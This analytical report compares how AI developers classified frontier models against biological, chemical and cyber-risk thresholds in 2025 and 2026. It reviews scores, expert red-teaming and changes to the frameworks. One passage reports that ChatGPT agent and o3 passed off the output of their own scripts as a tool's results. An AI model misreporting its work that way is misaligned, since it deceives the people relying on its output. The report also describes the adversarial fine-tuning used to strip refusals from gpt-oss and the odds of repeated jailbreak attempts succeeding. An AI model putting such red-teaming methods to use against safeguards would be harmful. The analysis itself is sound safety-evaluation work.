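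Deloitte helped produce much of this evidence. It graded the human trial, questioned the models, wrote the knowledge questions and helped design the virology tasks. If its staff were wrong about what makes an attack difficult, that mistake could have affected all four.

### Are the two decisions consistent?

If only one of the two models was to get ASL-3, Opus 4 was the right one. It scored higher than Sonnet 4 in the human trial and on both virology tasks, and the experts found it more worrying. No result in the main biology tests suggests that Anthropic should have applied ASL-3 to Sonnet 4 instead.

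Where Anthropic drew the line between them is harder to justify. It went beyond its published limits by declining to clear Opus 4, which was below the lower threshold in the trial. Yet it cleared Sonnet 4 even though the model was above the rule-out threshold on both virology tasks, which was more lenient than those limits. If Anthropic had held Sonnet 4 to the same standard as Opus 4, it would have needed to explain those two scores more fully.

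Both outcomes could follow from a single rule, under which a model is not cleared if it passes a rule-in line on any test or comes close to the limit in the human trial. Opus 4 did both and Sonnet 4 did neither. Anthropic may have reasoned roughly this way, but it never said which tests it weighted most heavily or how it combined them.

Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 had "not improved enough" to need ASL-3, and repeatedly noted that it was weaker than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman objected that being weaker than Opus 4 doesn't show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. He is right, since Opus 4 might have been far past the threshold and Sonnet 4 just past it.

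The comparison with Sonnet 3.7 better supports Anthropic's decision. Anthropic had already decided that Sonnet 3.7 didn't need ASL-3, and Sonnet 4 provided only slightly more uplift (1.70× against 1.53×). If the earlier decision was sound, the later one probably was too. But a company that repeats this argument for every small improvement runs into the shifting-goalpost problem, and Anthropic warned of a "frog-boiling effect" when discussing another of its biology tests.

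Anthropic had also set a demanding standard for clearing a model. The model had to be unlikely to reach the threshold even after foreseeable improvements in how people adapt and use it. Sonnet 4 may well have met that standard, and the expert findings are decent evidence that it did. But Anthropic also wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", which is hard to reconcile with two middle-zone virology scores and a score above the limit on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 was well supported as a precaution. The company showed much less of its reasoning for not applying it to Sonnet 4, though that decision was plausible.

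### How Anthropic classified later models

In August 2025, Anthropic kept ASL-3 as a precaution for Claude Opus 4.1, the successor to Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) said the model had not improved enough to require a new full assessment. The company ran automated tests anyway, without human participants, and Opus 4.1 scored 86% and 67% on the two virology tasks. In early September, the Opus 4 family was still the only one with the ASL-3 filters.

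By 2026 Anthropic had divided the question of chemical and biological weapons risk into two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical training in making or obtaining known chemical or biological weapons. It is close to the old CBRN-3 threshold, but it leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and adds a requirement of "serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 covers novel weapons, and a model reaches it if it could replace the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

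By July 2026, the Sonnet line was no longer exempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released that month, lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the models that the company "conservatively treated as having CB-1 capabilities", and Anthropic treated Opus 5 the same way. The company still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passed this threshold, but thought the answer mattered less once the protections were in place.

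Opus 5 scored 80.2% and 87.2% on the two virology tasks. In 2025, Anthropic had treated 80% as a rule-in threshold for ASL-3, but it now described scores above 80% as "notable" capability. Opus 4 had scored higher than Opus 5 on the first task a year earlier, so the test was probably no longer useful for distinguishing between strong models.

By then, the harder judgments were about CB-2. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It then decided that Opus 5 had not crossed it either, partly by arguing that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5, much as it had compared Sonnet 4 with Opus 4. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 scored about the same on the automated tests, but Anthropic relied on other evidence, including a small experiment in which each model had to run a 24-hour research project alone.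 Mythos 5 finished its one attempt, while an early version of Opus 5 did not finish either of its two.

By September, Anthropic was stating that Claude Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities", a firmer statement than it had made about Opus 4. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that this conclusion rested mostly on exercises in which people probed the model and found its strategic judgment and technical guidance inadequate.

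## Why did OpenAI treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology and not o3?

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology because it believed several small improvements in a row might together have taken its models past the threshold. It published no test result that clearly put ChatGPT agent above the threshold and o3 below it. The two models scored about the same on most biology tests, as did GPT-5, which OpenAI also treated as High.

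### From deep research to the June warning

In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web at length and writes reports. It was built on an early version of o3. OpenAI's framework at the time, since replaced, graded each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed a model's release only if the grade was medium or lower with protections in place. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) grades the risk from biological and chemical threats as medium because the tool could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI added that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices do the same, and that it expected them to reach that point "in the near future".

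In April, o3 and o4-mini became the first models OpenAI judged under its revised framework. The Safety Advisory Group decided that neither reached High. In the system card for the two models, OpenAI repeated its February reasoning almost word for word. It said the models could help experts, but that the added risk was limited because experts already know a great deal. OpenAI again described helping novices as the next step.

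OpenAI publicly warned on 18 June, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), that it expected upcoming models to reach High. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, predicted in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that "some of the successors of our o3" would reach that level. OpenAI still placed o3 itself below High, though it had already given the model early versions of the protections it was building for High models.

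ChatGPT agent followed a month later, on 17 July, and was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology.

### What separated ChatGPT agent from o3

OpenAI's own tests hardly separate the two models. The most informative are the ones with human baselines:

| Test | Human baselines | o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended (finding the error in a laboratory protocol) | Median expert 42%; expert consensus 54% | Below both in the July rerun | Best of the models tested, but below both |
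| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (multiple-choice) | 80th-percentile expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | Between the two | Between the two |

The second test consists of unpublished questions that OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Some of the answers are known only to people in the field, and others only to people who have tried the procedure themselves. A model that scores above 63% did better than about four in five of the specialists with doctorates who took the test. That is some evidence that it could give a novice the knowledge they lack, although a novice in the lab, unlike a model taking the test, has no list of options to choose from. The ProtocolQA results are evidence against this, since a model that often misses the error in a protocol will often leave a novice stuck. Both points apply equally to o3 and ChatGPT agent.

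The other internal tests add little. OpenAI reported that both o3 and ChatGPT agent scored above 20% at each of five stages of making a biological threat, from idea to release. OpenAI had considered that test close to saturation since April. On SecureBio's virology questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models.

SecureBio's assessment provides the best evidence of a difference between ChatGPT agent and o3. ChatGPT agent did better only on tasks that required gathering many sources, most clearly when it answered four of ten World-Class Biology questions to o3's 1.5. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. In the SecureBio results for GPT-5 that OpenAI published in August, o3 averaged 44% on World-Class Biology. The ten questions therefore exposed a real weakness in o3 but were a poor guide to its general level.

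Some of SecureBio's other findings also do not distinguish the models. ChatGPT agent got a perfect score in nearly every run of a task that involves designing DNA fragments, but a helpful-only version of o3 also got a perfect score on it in the August results. When ChatGPT agent could not install a protein-design tool, it wrote its own scripts and passed off their output as the tool's, which SecureBio had also seen o3 do.

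Three findings do suggest that ChatGPT agent was more capable than o3. In a simulated attempt to acquire a pathogen, it only partly succeeded but got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. It was better than o3 at identifying the approaches that would do the most harm for the least effort. Two virologists who spent about ten hours trying to misuse it found that it could handle a request with several parts, such as background, experimental design and practical help, in a single exchange. This last ability may matter most for novices, who often don't know what to ask next.

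OpenAI also invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They rated its success at about 7.7 on average, on a scale of 1 to 10. It performed about as well as a specialist on questions of knowledge and troubleshooting, but was less reliable at carrying out tasks with tools, partly because of technical glitches and incomplete answers.

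The experts thought the model could significantly help users, but mainly graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. A less experienced person, such as an undergraduate with some biology, would still need practical skill and judgment. The model also made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person. The experts were most worried about persistent, resourceful novices.

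These findings fit OpenAI's High threshold imperfectly, because the threshold concerns novices and the experts saw the greatest benefit for people with more expertise. The findings also can't show that ChatGPT agent was more dangerous than o3. The experts compared ChatGPT agent with other models they knew, but OpenAI did not publish the comparison, and its assessment of o3 included no similar exercise.

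### The argument from small steps

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the model as High because earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and recent gains that each looked minor could together move a model across it.

Adding up the improvements across successive models guards against the shifting-goalpost problem. Suppose the threshold is 100 on some scale of dangerous capability, and successive models reach 92, 95, 98 and 101. A developer that acts only when a model is much better than the previous one will never act, because each step is only three points.

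However, it doesn't show which model was the first to cross the threshold. OpenAI's threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, so o3's total improvement over that baseline also mattered. If tests are accurate only to within ten points, a model that scores 95 may already have crossed a threshold of 100. A cautious developer would therefore start protecting its models well before its best estimate reached 100.

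OpenAI's descriptions of its models make the difficulty plain:

| Release in 2025 | Determination in biology | How close OpenAI thought it was to High |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research, February | Medium, under the older framework | "On the cusp" |
| o3 and o4-mini, April | Below High | "On the cusp" |
| ChatGPT agent, July | Treated as High | An "incremental improvement" on models "already on the cusp" |
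| GPT-5 (reasoning model), August | Treated as High | "Remains on the cusp" |

OpenAI used the same phrase for models it designated High and models it did not. If being on the cusp, and possibly over it, was enough for a precautionary designation in July and August, OpenAI should also have designated o3 in April, and arguably deep research before it. OpenAI broke no rule by waiting, because its framework allows but does not require precautions when in doubt.

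Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch raised a more basic objection in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which was that OpenAI never explained how it concluded that its models were on the cusp of High, or what result would change its mind. If he is right, OpenAI never gave outsiders a reason to believe that o3 was below High. Its models beat most specialists on some tests and fell short on others, and the company did not say how it weighed these results.

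OpenAI has a reasonable defence, though it has never set it out in full. Some release has to be the first to count as High, and the one before it will always look similar. ChatGPT agent had one real advantage over o3, in searching for and combining sources. By June, OpenAI had also applied early versions of its planned monitoring and blocking to o3, and was using the experience to improve its automated systems and human review. The delay in treating a model as High may therefore have made the public only slightly less safe.

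The defence is persuasive about the risk from o3 but much less so about the decision not to classify it as High. A threshold is supposed to describe what a model can do, whether or not the developer has protections ready. If OpenAI had classified o3 as High in April, its framework would have barred release until the company had sufficiently minimised the risk, and it was still building the protections to do that. Nothing published shows that this influenced the Safety Advisory Group, but it gave OpenAI a commercial reason to make the High classification later, and the test results alone don't explain the timing.

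According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI's safety staff thought that releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". If he was right, the same seems at least partly true of o3.

### GPT-5 and "organizational readiness"

OpenAI gave a different reason for treating GPT-5 as High, which makes that decision a useful check on the cumulative argument. It wrote that the decision was "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for future, possibly more capable updates. In other words, it wanted its staff and systems to be running High protections before a model clearly needed them.

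SecureBio's results suggest that GPT-5 added little in biology. These are its scores for the ordinary, safety-trained versions of GPT-5's reasoning model and o3:

| SecureBio benchmark | o3 | GPT-5 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 42.0% | 41.4% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 58.3% | 53.7% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 49.2% | 48.0% | 32.4% |
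| World-Class Biology | 44.1% | 47.6% | – |

The helpful-only versions were just as close overall. GPT-5 was seven points ahead in molecular biology and three points behind on human pathogens. On a long task that involved designing a piece of DNA for virology work, the two scored 0.825 and 0.830. The results of OpenAI's own tests were similar, with o3 still the best model on the tacit-knowledge questions and GPT-5 one point ahead on a new set of troubleshooting problems.

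In August, OpenAI applied High protections to GPT-5, which was about as capable in biology as o3, the model it had left below High in April. This may well have been good policy, but the difference in treatment did not come from a measured difference in biological capability.

The sequence of decisions is easier to explain if OpenAI followed an unstated rule of treating each new leading model as High once its protections were ready, even if the model was only close to the High threshold. That rule fits every decision from February to August about models that OpenAI kept on its own servers.

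### The open-weight models

On 5 August, two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, open-weight models that anyone can download, run and retrain. Whether they were classed as High mattered more than for any other OpenAI release that year, because a High model needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, and OpenAI can't reliably maintain safeguards on a model it has published. Users can train away the refusals, and OpenAI has no accounts to suspend and cannot recall the files. In practice, a finding of High would probably have ruled out the release.

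A test of the model as released would therefore have shown little about what an attacker could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. Then they trained it to search the web and solve biology problems. Protocol debugging was its weakest area, so they had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained the model to find the errors.

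The retrained model was still slightly weaker than o3 on OpenAI's internal tests, scoring one point higher on tacit knowledge and lower on the other benchmarks. On SecureBio's tests, it was about level with o3 on average. It remained below the expert baseline on protocol debugging. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

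Wallace and colleagues wrote that the retrained model fell short of o3, "a model which itself is below" High. If o3's classification was doubtful, this comparison is weaker evidence that the retrained model was also below High. By then OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT agent as High and had warned that the agent's predecessors were on the cusp. A model roughly as capable as one of those predecessors would seem to call for the same caution.

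Some direct evidence also supported the determination. The retrained model could not interpret images, which limits its use in a laboratory, and it did poorly at debugging protocols. But ChatGPT agent had also fallen short of the experts on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI treated it as High anyway.

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added training data on protocol errors and created a debugging test whose answers the model could not find online. One of the urgent recommendations was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI declined, saying that the test gave a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. If a model has to do well on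 ProtocolQA to count as High, keeping the test also makes High harder to reach.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It concluded that the release would not, because another open model already scored about as well on most tests. That comparison depended on when it was made. OpenAI at first mainly used a version of DeepSeek R1, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which came out during the assessment and narrowed the gap. OpenAI did not retrain the rival models or give them the same tools, so it probably underestimated them and overstated its own model's lead.

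Rival open models are relevant to whether the release would do much additional harm, but not to whether the model was High, since that threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Wallace and colleagues recognised the danger of considering only the additional harm, warning that a series of open releases might gradually push capabilities to High or beyond "even without any clear step change". OpenAI had made the same argument about ChatGPT agent 19 days earlier.

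OpenAI's decision not to treat gpt-oss as High is defensible given the model's scores, but it was less cautious than the ChatGPT agent decision, even though mistakes would be harder to correct. When OpenAI was unsure about ChatGPT agent, it treated the model as High, although it could have tightened the protections or withdrawn the product at any time. It was also unsure about gpt-oss, but released it even though it could do neither afterwards. The unstated rule that fits OpenAI's other decisions doesn't fit this one, unless being slightly weaker than o3 meant a model was no longer on the cusp of High.

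### Classifications since GPT-5

OpenAI later extended its High protections to its faster models. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI treated only the reasoning model as High in biology. In May 2026 it treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in both biology and cybersecurity, the first time it had done so for an Instant model in either area.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity a few months after it first did so in biology. It judged that none of the 2025 models discussed here reached the cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the first general-purpose model with protections for High capability in cybersecurity.

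OpenAI had also begun to sell biological expertise as a separate product. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges that such capabilities can be used for harmful purposes as well as useful ones.

OpenAI has since taken o3 out of production. In April 2026 it added a section on another subject to o3's system card but left the original determination unchanged, so o3 is still officially below High.

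## What did Google DeepMind's early-warning alerts decide?

Google DeepMind's alerts determined when it would examine a model more closely and plan safeguards for it, not whether the model had reached a critical capability level (CCL). When the company released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, it had not settled whether the model had reached the CCL for CBRN. It gave its answer in November, in one sentence of a report on a different model.

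### What an alert requires

Google needs an alert below the CCL because it tests models at intervals, and a model safely below the CCL in one round may have a successor that passes it before the next. Suppose a CCL sits at 100 on some scale and models gain at most 15 points between rounds. An alert at 85 would then give enough warning, because any model below 85 would have a successor below 100. If progress sped up to 25 points a round, the same alert would come too late. The framework therefore lets the company test more often or move the alert.

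Version 2.0 of the framework, which Google DeepMind published in February 2025, applied to both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think. After an alert, the company had to assess how far the model was from the CCL and get an internal body to approve its response plan. The plan could include putting the release on hold if the available safeguards might not be enough.

The framework set no deadline for the assessment and did not require Google to finish it before release or publish the result. It required a safety case only for a model that had reached a CCL. Unlike Anthropic's policy, it had no rule for a model that might have reached one.

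### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, where it normally summarises a model's safety tests. On 2 April a spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Fortune (2025) reported that there was still no card a week later, and noted that Google had promised at the Seoul summit to be open about its risk assessments and their outcomes.

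When Google did report its results, it said no version of the model up to mid-June had reached a CCL. The model had reached the early-warning alert for one of the two cyber CCLs, and Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the CCL itself. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

In CBRN, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached neither the alert nor the CCL, but it gave accurate, detailed technical answers that might lower barriers at several stages of an attack. Google judged that these answers were only a modest improvement on what a person could find by searching, and that much of the information was already available from Gemini 2.0. The model also did not "consistently or completely" get a user through the steps where attackers tend to get stuck.

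Outside groups tested a May version of the model, so their findings could not have informed the original release in March. Google says it ran its own tests before that release, but nobody outside the company could judge the results when the model came out.

Google also inferred from the absence of a CBRN alert that no model developed before the next regular round of tests was likely to reach the CCL. About six weeks after the last version covered by that forecast, Google released a model without being able to rule out that it had reached the CCL.

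### Deep Think and the CBRN alert

Google ran its full set of tests on Deep Think because the model differed so much from earlier versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The evidence on CBRN came from four kinds of test.

The first consisted of multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry from three public benchmarks. The testers shuffled the order of the answers over 100 runs so that a model could not gain by favoring, say, the first option. Deep Think beat the next best Gemini model on every benchmark. But the tests could only rule out that a model had reached the CCL, so high scores could not show that Deep Think had reached it.

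In the second, specialists judged the model's written answers to open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Some were questions a layperson might ask, and others would challenge someone with a doctorate and years of experience. Deep Think's answers were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate than those of earlier models, and a few were practical enough that an attacker might have been able to act on them. But the model still did not reliably get past all the main bottlenecks. Google had found the same of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that was its main reason for deciding that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the CCL.

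Google DeepMind said it issued the alert mainly because of the third test, expert red-teaming, and the model's general capabilities. In the red-teaming, eight internal and seven external experts worked through selected attack scenarios from start to finish, looking for what an attacker with few resources would need. Google DeepMind asked them how much the model would raise the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but estimated that the model gave "substantial uplift" over web searches in some parts of the process.

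A panel of fifteen experts is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but their estimates are opinions about attacks that nobody carried out. Google didn't publish the estimates or the level that would have counted as reaching the CCL. It also said it added the exercise for Deep Think, so some of the difference from Gemini 2.5 Pro may have come from more extensive testing.

Independent groups also tested the model with their own methods, but had reached only interim conclusions by the release. They found that it planned better and gave some specific technical help that a user could act on. They also found errors that only an expert would notice, which is a serious limitation for the attacker described in the CCL. These groups had usually found that earlier Gemini models could outline a strategy but not supply the complete, error-free instructions needed to carry it out.

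Google concluded that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to reach the alert, and that "further study" was needed to decide on the CCL. It released the model without waiting for that study, after adding safeguards and writing a safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. Google's security was already at the level it recommended for the CCL. In effect, Google took the main steps required for a model that reaches the CCL, without deciding that Deep Think had reached it.

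### Why the cyber results did not amount to a CCL

Google had two cyber CCLs in 2025 and tested for each with a different set of hacking challenges. Cyber Autonomy Level 1 describes a model that can drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations, for instance by automating them. Cyber Uplift Level 1 describes a model that helps people carry out high-impact attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure, for a tenth of the cost or less. Both models had reached the alert for Cyber Uplift Level 1.

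| Challenges solved | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy suite: easy | 74 of 76 | 73 of 76 |
| Autonomy suite: medium | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Autonomy suite: hard | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Key skills (uplift): easy | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Key skills (uplift): medium | 14 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Key skills (uplift): hard | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Deep Think solved all the medium autonomy challenges, but these are only at the level of a graduate student, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already solved most of them. It failed ten of the 13 hard challenges, which are at the level of an experienced professional and closer to real attacks, even though one success in ten attempts at a challenge would have counted as solving it. A model with that record is unlikely to be able to automate whole attacks, so Google judged that Deep Think had not reached the autonomy CCL.

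That suite can't rule out uplift, so Google relied instead on the key skills benchmark, which covers reconnaissance, building and using tools, and staying hidden. Deep Think seems to have done worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard challenges, but Google had made a few challenges more difficult between the two tests. When both models were tested on the same version, Google DeepMind found that Deep Think did better overall but still struggled with the hard challenges.

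The argument for issuing an alert without declaring that the model had reached the CCL is therefore plausible. Solving a third to a half of the professional-level challenges is enough to suggest that a successor might soon be dangerous, but it falls well short of showing a tenfold saving. Google gave no method for converting the number of solved challenges into an estimated saving. Its cybersecurity experts made a judgment based on the scores and records of individual attempts, so a reader can't tell whether solving eight or twelve challenges would have changed it.

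### How Google settled the Deep Think question

In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), Google DeepMind wrote that it could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the CBRN CCL, but that "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". It didn't say when it had finished the analysis, what new tests it had run or whether the outside groups agreed. In July 2026, its public list of safety reports included one for Gemini 3 Pro but no separate one for Deep Think.

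It is also unclear which version of the CCL the analysis used, because Google had rewritten the definition in September. The old version covered significant help for "a low-resourced actor" toward a mass casualty event. The new one applies if a model gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". It covers more kinds of attacker, but focuses less on what the model can do and more on how much harm would probably follow.

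Expected harm is the probability that an attack succeeds multiplied by the damage it would do. A model can help a lot with one step of an attack while adding little to expected harm. For example, if an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each of four steps and a 1% chance of completing a fifth, help that raises one of the first four to 90% increases the chance of overall success only from about 0.06% to 0.11%. The fifteen experts had found substantial uplift in some parts of an attack. That might have been enough to leave doubt about whether the model had reached the CCL under the old wording, but it could easily add little to expected harm, which is what the new wording measures.

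Google could have reached its November verdict on Deep Think under either definition. It did not say which one it applied, so outsiders know what the company concluded but have almost no way to check it.

### The later Gemini models

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert, although Deep Think had reached it three months earlier. On the public benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro was notably better than Deep Think at planning DNA cloning, and its virology score was not significantly different, so the result was not due to the newer model knowing less biology.

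Google said the alert in the updated framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The red-teamers also now had a summary of what the internet alone could provide for each stage of a scenario, and tried to get something better from the model. They found minimal uplift, mostly time saved. Outside testers of chemical and biological risks thought the model might save technically trained users time, but was of little use to less trained ones and sometimes made them worse off. Those who tested radiological and nuclear risks rated its potential for misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four grades.

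Google also drew on early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work with either language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or only the internet. The trial is much more direct evidence of whether models help novices do such work than a survey of experts, but it tested neither Deep Think nor Gemini 3 Pro.

There are good reasons to think the 2025 alert was too sensitive, and the new methods are better in some respects. But Google changed the definition, the alert and the tests together, and never said whether Deep Think would have reached the new alert. Readers therefore can't tell from its record how much of the improvement came from better evidence and how much from a higher bar.

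Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports that the model was still below the CBRN alert. Google tested it mainly in Deep Think mode, so the lower CBRN finding was not just a result of testing an ordinary model instead of one built for extended reasoning. The model provided "highly accurate and actionable" information, where Gemini 3 Pro's had been only "occasionally actionable", but Google judged the new model's information too incomplete at critical stages to reach the CCL.

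In cybersecurity, by contrast, the alert stayed in effect. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard key skills challenges, although Google counted two that it solved through an unintended shortcut. Because the model had solved nearly all of the old benchmark, Google DeepMind turned to 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks in several stages. The model completed none of them, and Google took this as confirmation that it was below the CCL. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable at hacking, but it too reached only the alert threshold and not the CCL.

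The new challenges are more realistic, and Google had begun work on them because it expected the old ones to become too easy. But it had rewritten this CCL too. The 2025 version set the threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks. The newer version instead requires "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, without giving a figure that readers could assess.

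In April 2026 Google changed the alerts. In mid-2025 it had described them as significantly below the CCLs, but version 3.1 of the framework puts them only "marginally earlier". When a model reaches an alert, Google DeepMind can now also respond by updating the alert threshold, if it considers the risk acceptable and the model still far from the CCL. That makes sense if the alert came too early, but it also lets a company respond to a warning by changing when the next one comes. Google announced each of the earlier versions in a press release but not this one, according to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

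The same version introduced a lower level for CBRN, called a tracked capability level, for models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses this level and the CCL separately. The new level is for smaller attacks rather than weaker evidence, so it does not replace the undecided category that Deep Think occupied. It can still be unclear whether a model has reached either level.

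### Honest uncertainty or a convenient delay?

The case that Google acted in good faith over Deep Think is fairly strong. It could have repeated its reasoning about Gemini 2.5 Pro, pointed to the remaining bottlenecks and declared Deep Think below the CCL. Instead it commissioned a more thorough test, published an awkward result and added safeguards. Leaving open whether the model had reached the CCL also spared Google little work, because it had already written the safety case and had the required security in place.

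By November, Google DeepMind had also formally named the undecided category. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it now designates the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. This rule is close to Anthropic's and fills the gap in version 2.0.

There are also some grounds for the suspicious reading. If Google had found that Deep Think had reached the CCL, it would have had to explain why any later model of similar ability had not. While the question was open, the safeguards were a voluntary precaution, and Google had promised no date for an answer. By the time it gave one, it had already replaced the definition and the alert. Nothing published shows that Google planned this, but an outsider could not have told whether it had.

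"More evaluation needed" was probably an honest description of what Google knew on 1 August. Google did less well afterwards, when it published its conclusion without the evidence. A company that releases a model while still deciding whether the model is dangerous owes the public the evidence for its eventual decision.

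## How did other developers classify models of similar strength?

xAI's Grok 4 was about as capable as OpenAI's o3, but xAI never stated whether the model had reached a capability threshold. In 2025 the company's only numerical limit for biology and chemistry concerned how often its models answered dangerous questions. Meta judged an open model by comparing it with open models that people could already download. Amazon tested its strongest model against a capability threshold and cleared it for release. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had published no biology evaluations by June 2025, according to Ho and Berg.

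Outsiders can draw different conclusions from these outcomes. If a developer finds a model below a capability threshold, outsiders know what the developer thinks the model can't do and can dispute it with evidence. If the developer uses another kind of limit, a model can pass and still have a dangerous capability. If the developer publishes no determination, outsiders can't conclude that the model is safe, dangerous or untested.

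### What xAI measured in Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without publishing any safety tests, although it had promised at the Seoul summit to be open about its models' capabilities and risks. Fortune (2025) asked the company about a week later whether a system card existed or would appear, and got no answer. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, which contains its limits, has the same date.

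xAI removed the model's safeguards for the capability tests. Grok 4 found the error in 47% of a set of altered laboratory protocols, compared with 38.4% for human experts. It scored 60% on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, where the expert average is 22.1%, though that average is for the full test, which includes images. xAI described these as "expert-level biology capabilities" and as its area of highest concern. It published no trial with human participants, which the Future of Life Institute had found only at Anthropic.

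Because of these results, xAI added filters for requests related to biological and chemical weapons. It concluded that Grok 4, with its safeguards, posed a low risk of malicious use. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* explains that a developer can argue a model is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous capabilities or that it is safe even if it has them. The essay lists xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that had begun to use the second argument.

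So xAI treated Grok 4 as capable enough to need special protection. But it didn't name a level the model had reached or say when it had added the filters, so outsiders can't tell how well protected the model was in its first six weeks.

### A limit on answers instead of capability

xAI (2025) committed to deploying a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" questions about biology and chemistry, on a benchmark that the company had built with SecureBio. The framework also lists capability tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, but sets no score on them that would require stronger safeguards.

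A highly capable model can meet a limit of this kind, because the limit applies to how many restricted questions a model answers, not how useful the answers are. Suppose one model knows only textbook biology and answers 10 of 100 restricted questions. It fails, even though its answers wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. A second model could guide a novice through every step of an attack but answers only 4 of the questions, so it passes. It would still pass if it knew far more, as long as it answered no more of them.

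Even four answers in 100 may be too many. If each reworded request had an independent 4% chance of being answered, an attacker would have an 87% chance of getting at least one answer in 50 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that blocks a topic once will probably block it again. The company might also close the account before an attempt succeeds.

There is a good case for testing the protected model, because while a model stays on its developer's servers, outsiders can misuse only what it tells them or does for them. Its answers are therefore a better guide to the real risk than its score on a biology exam. But the test has to resemble what attackers do. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that xAI had not specified whether its answer rate included jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards. The limit also offers no protection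 against someone who steals the weights and removes the refusals.

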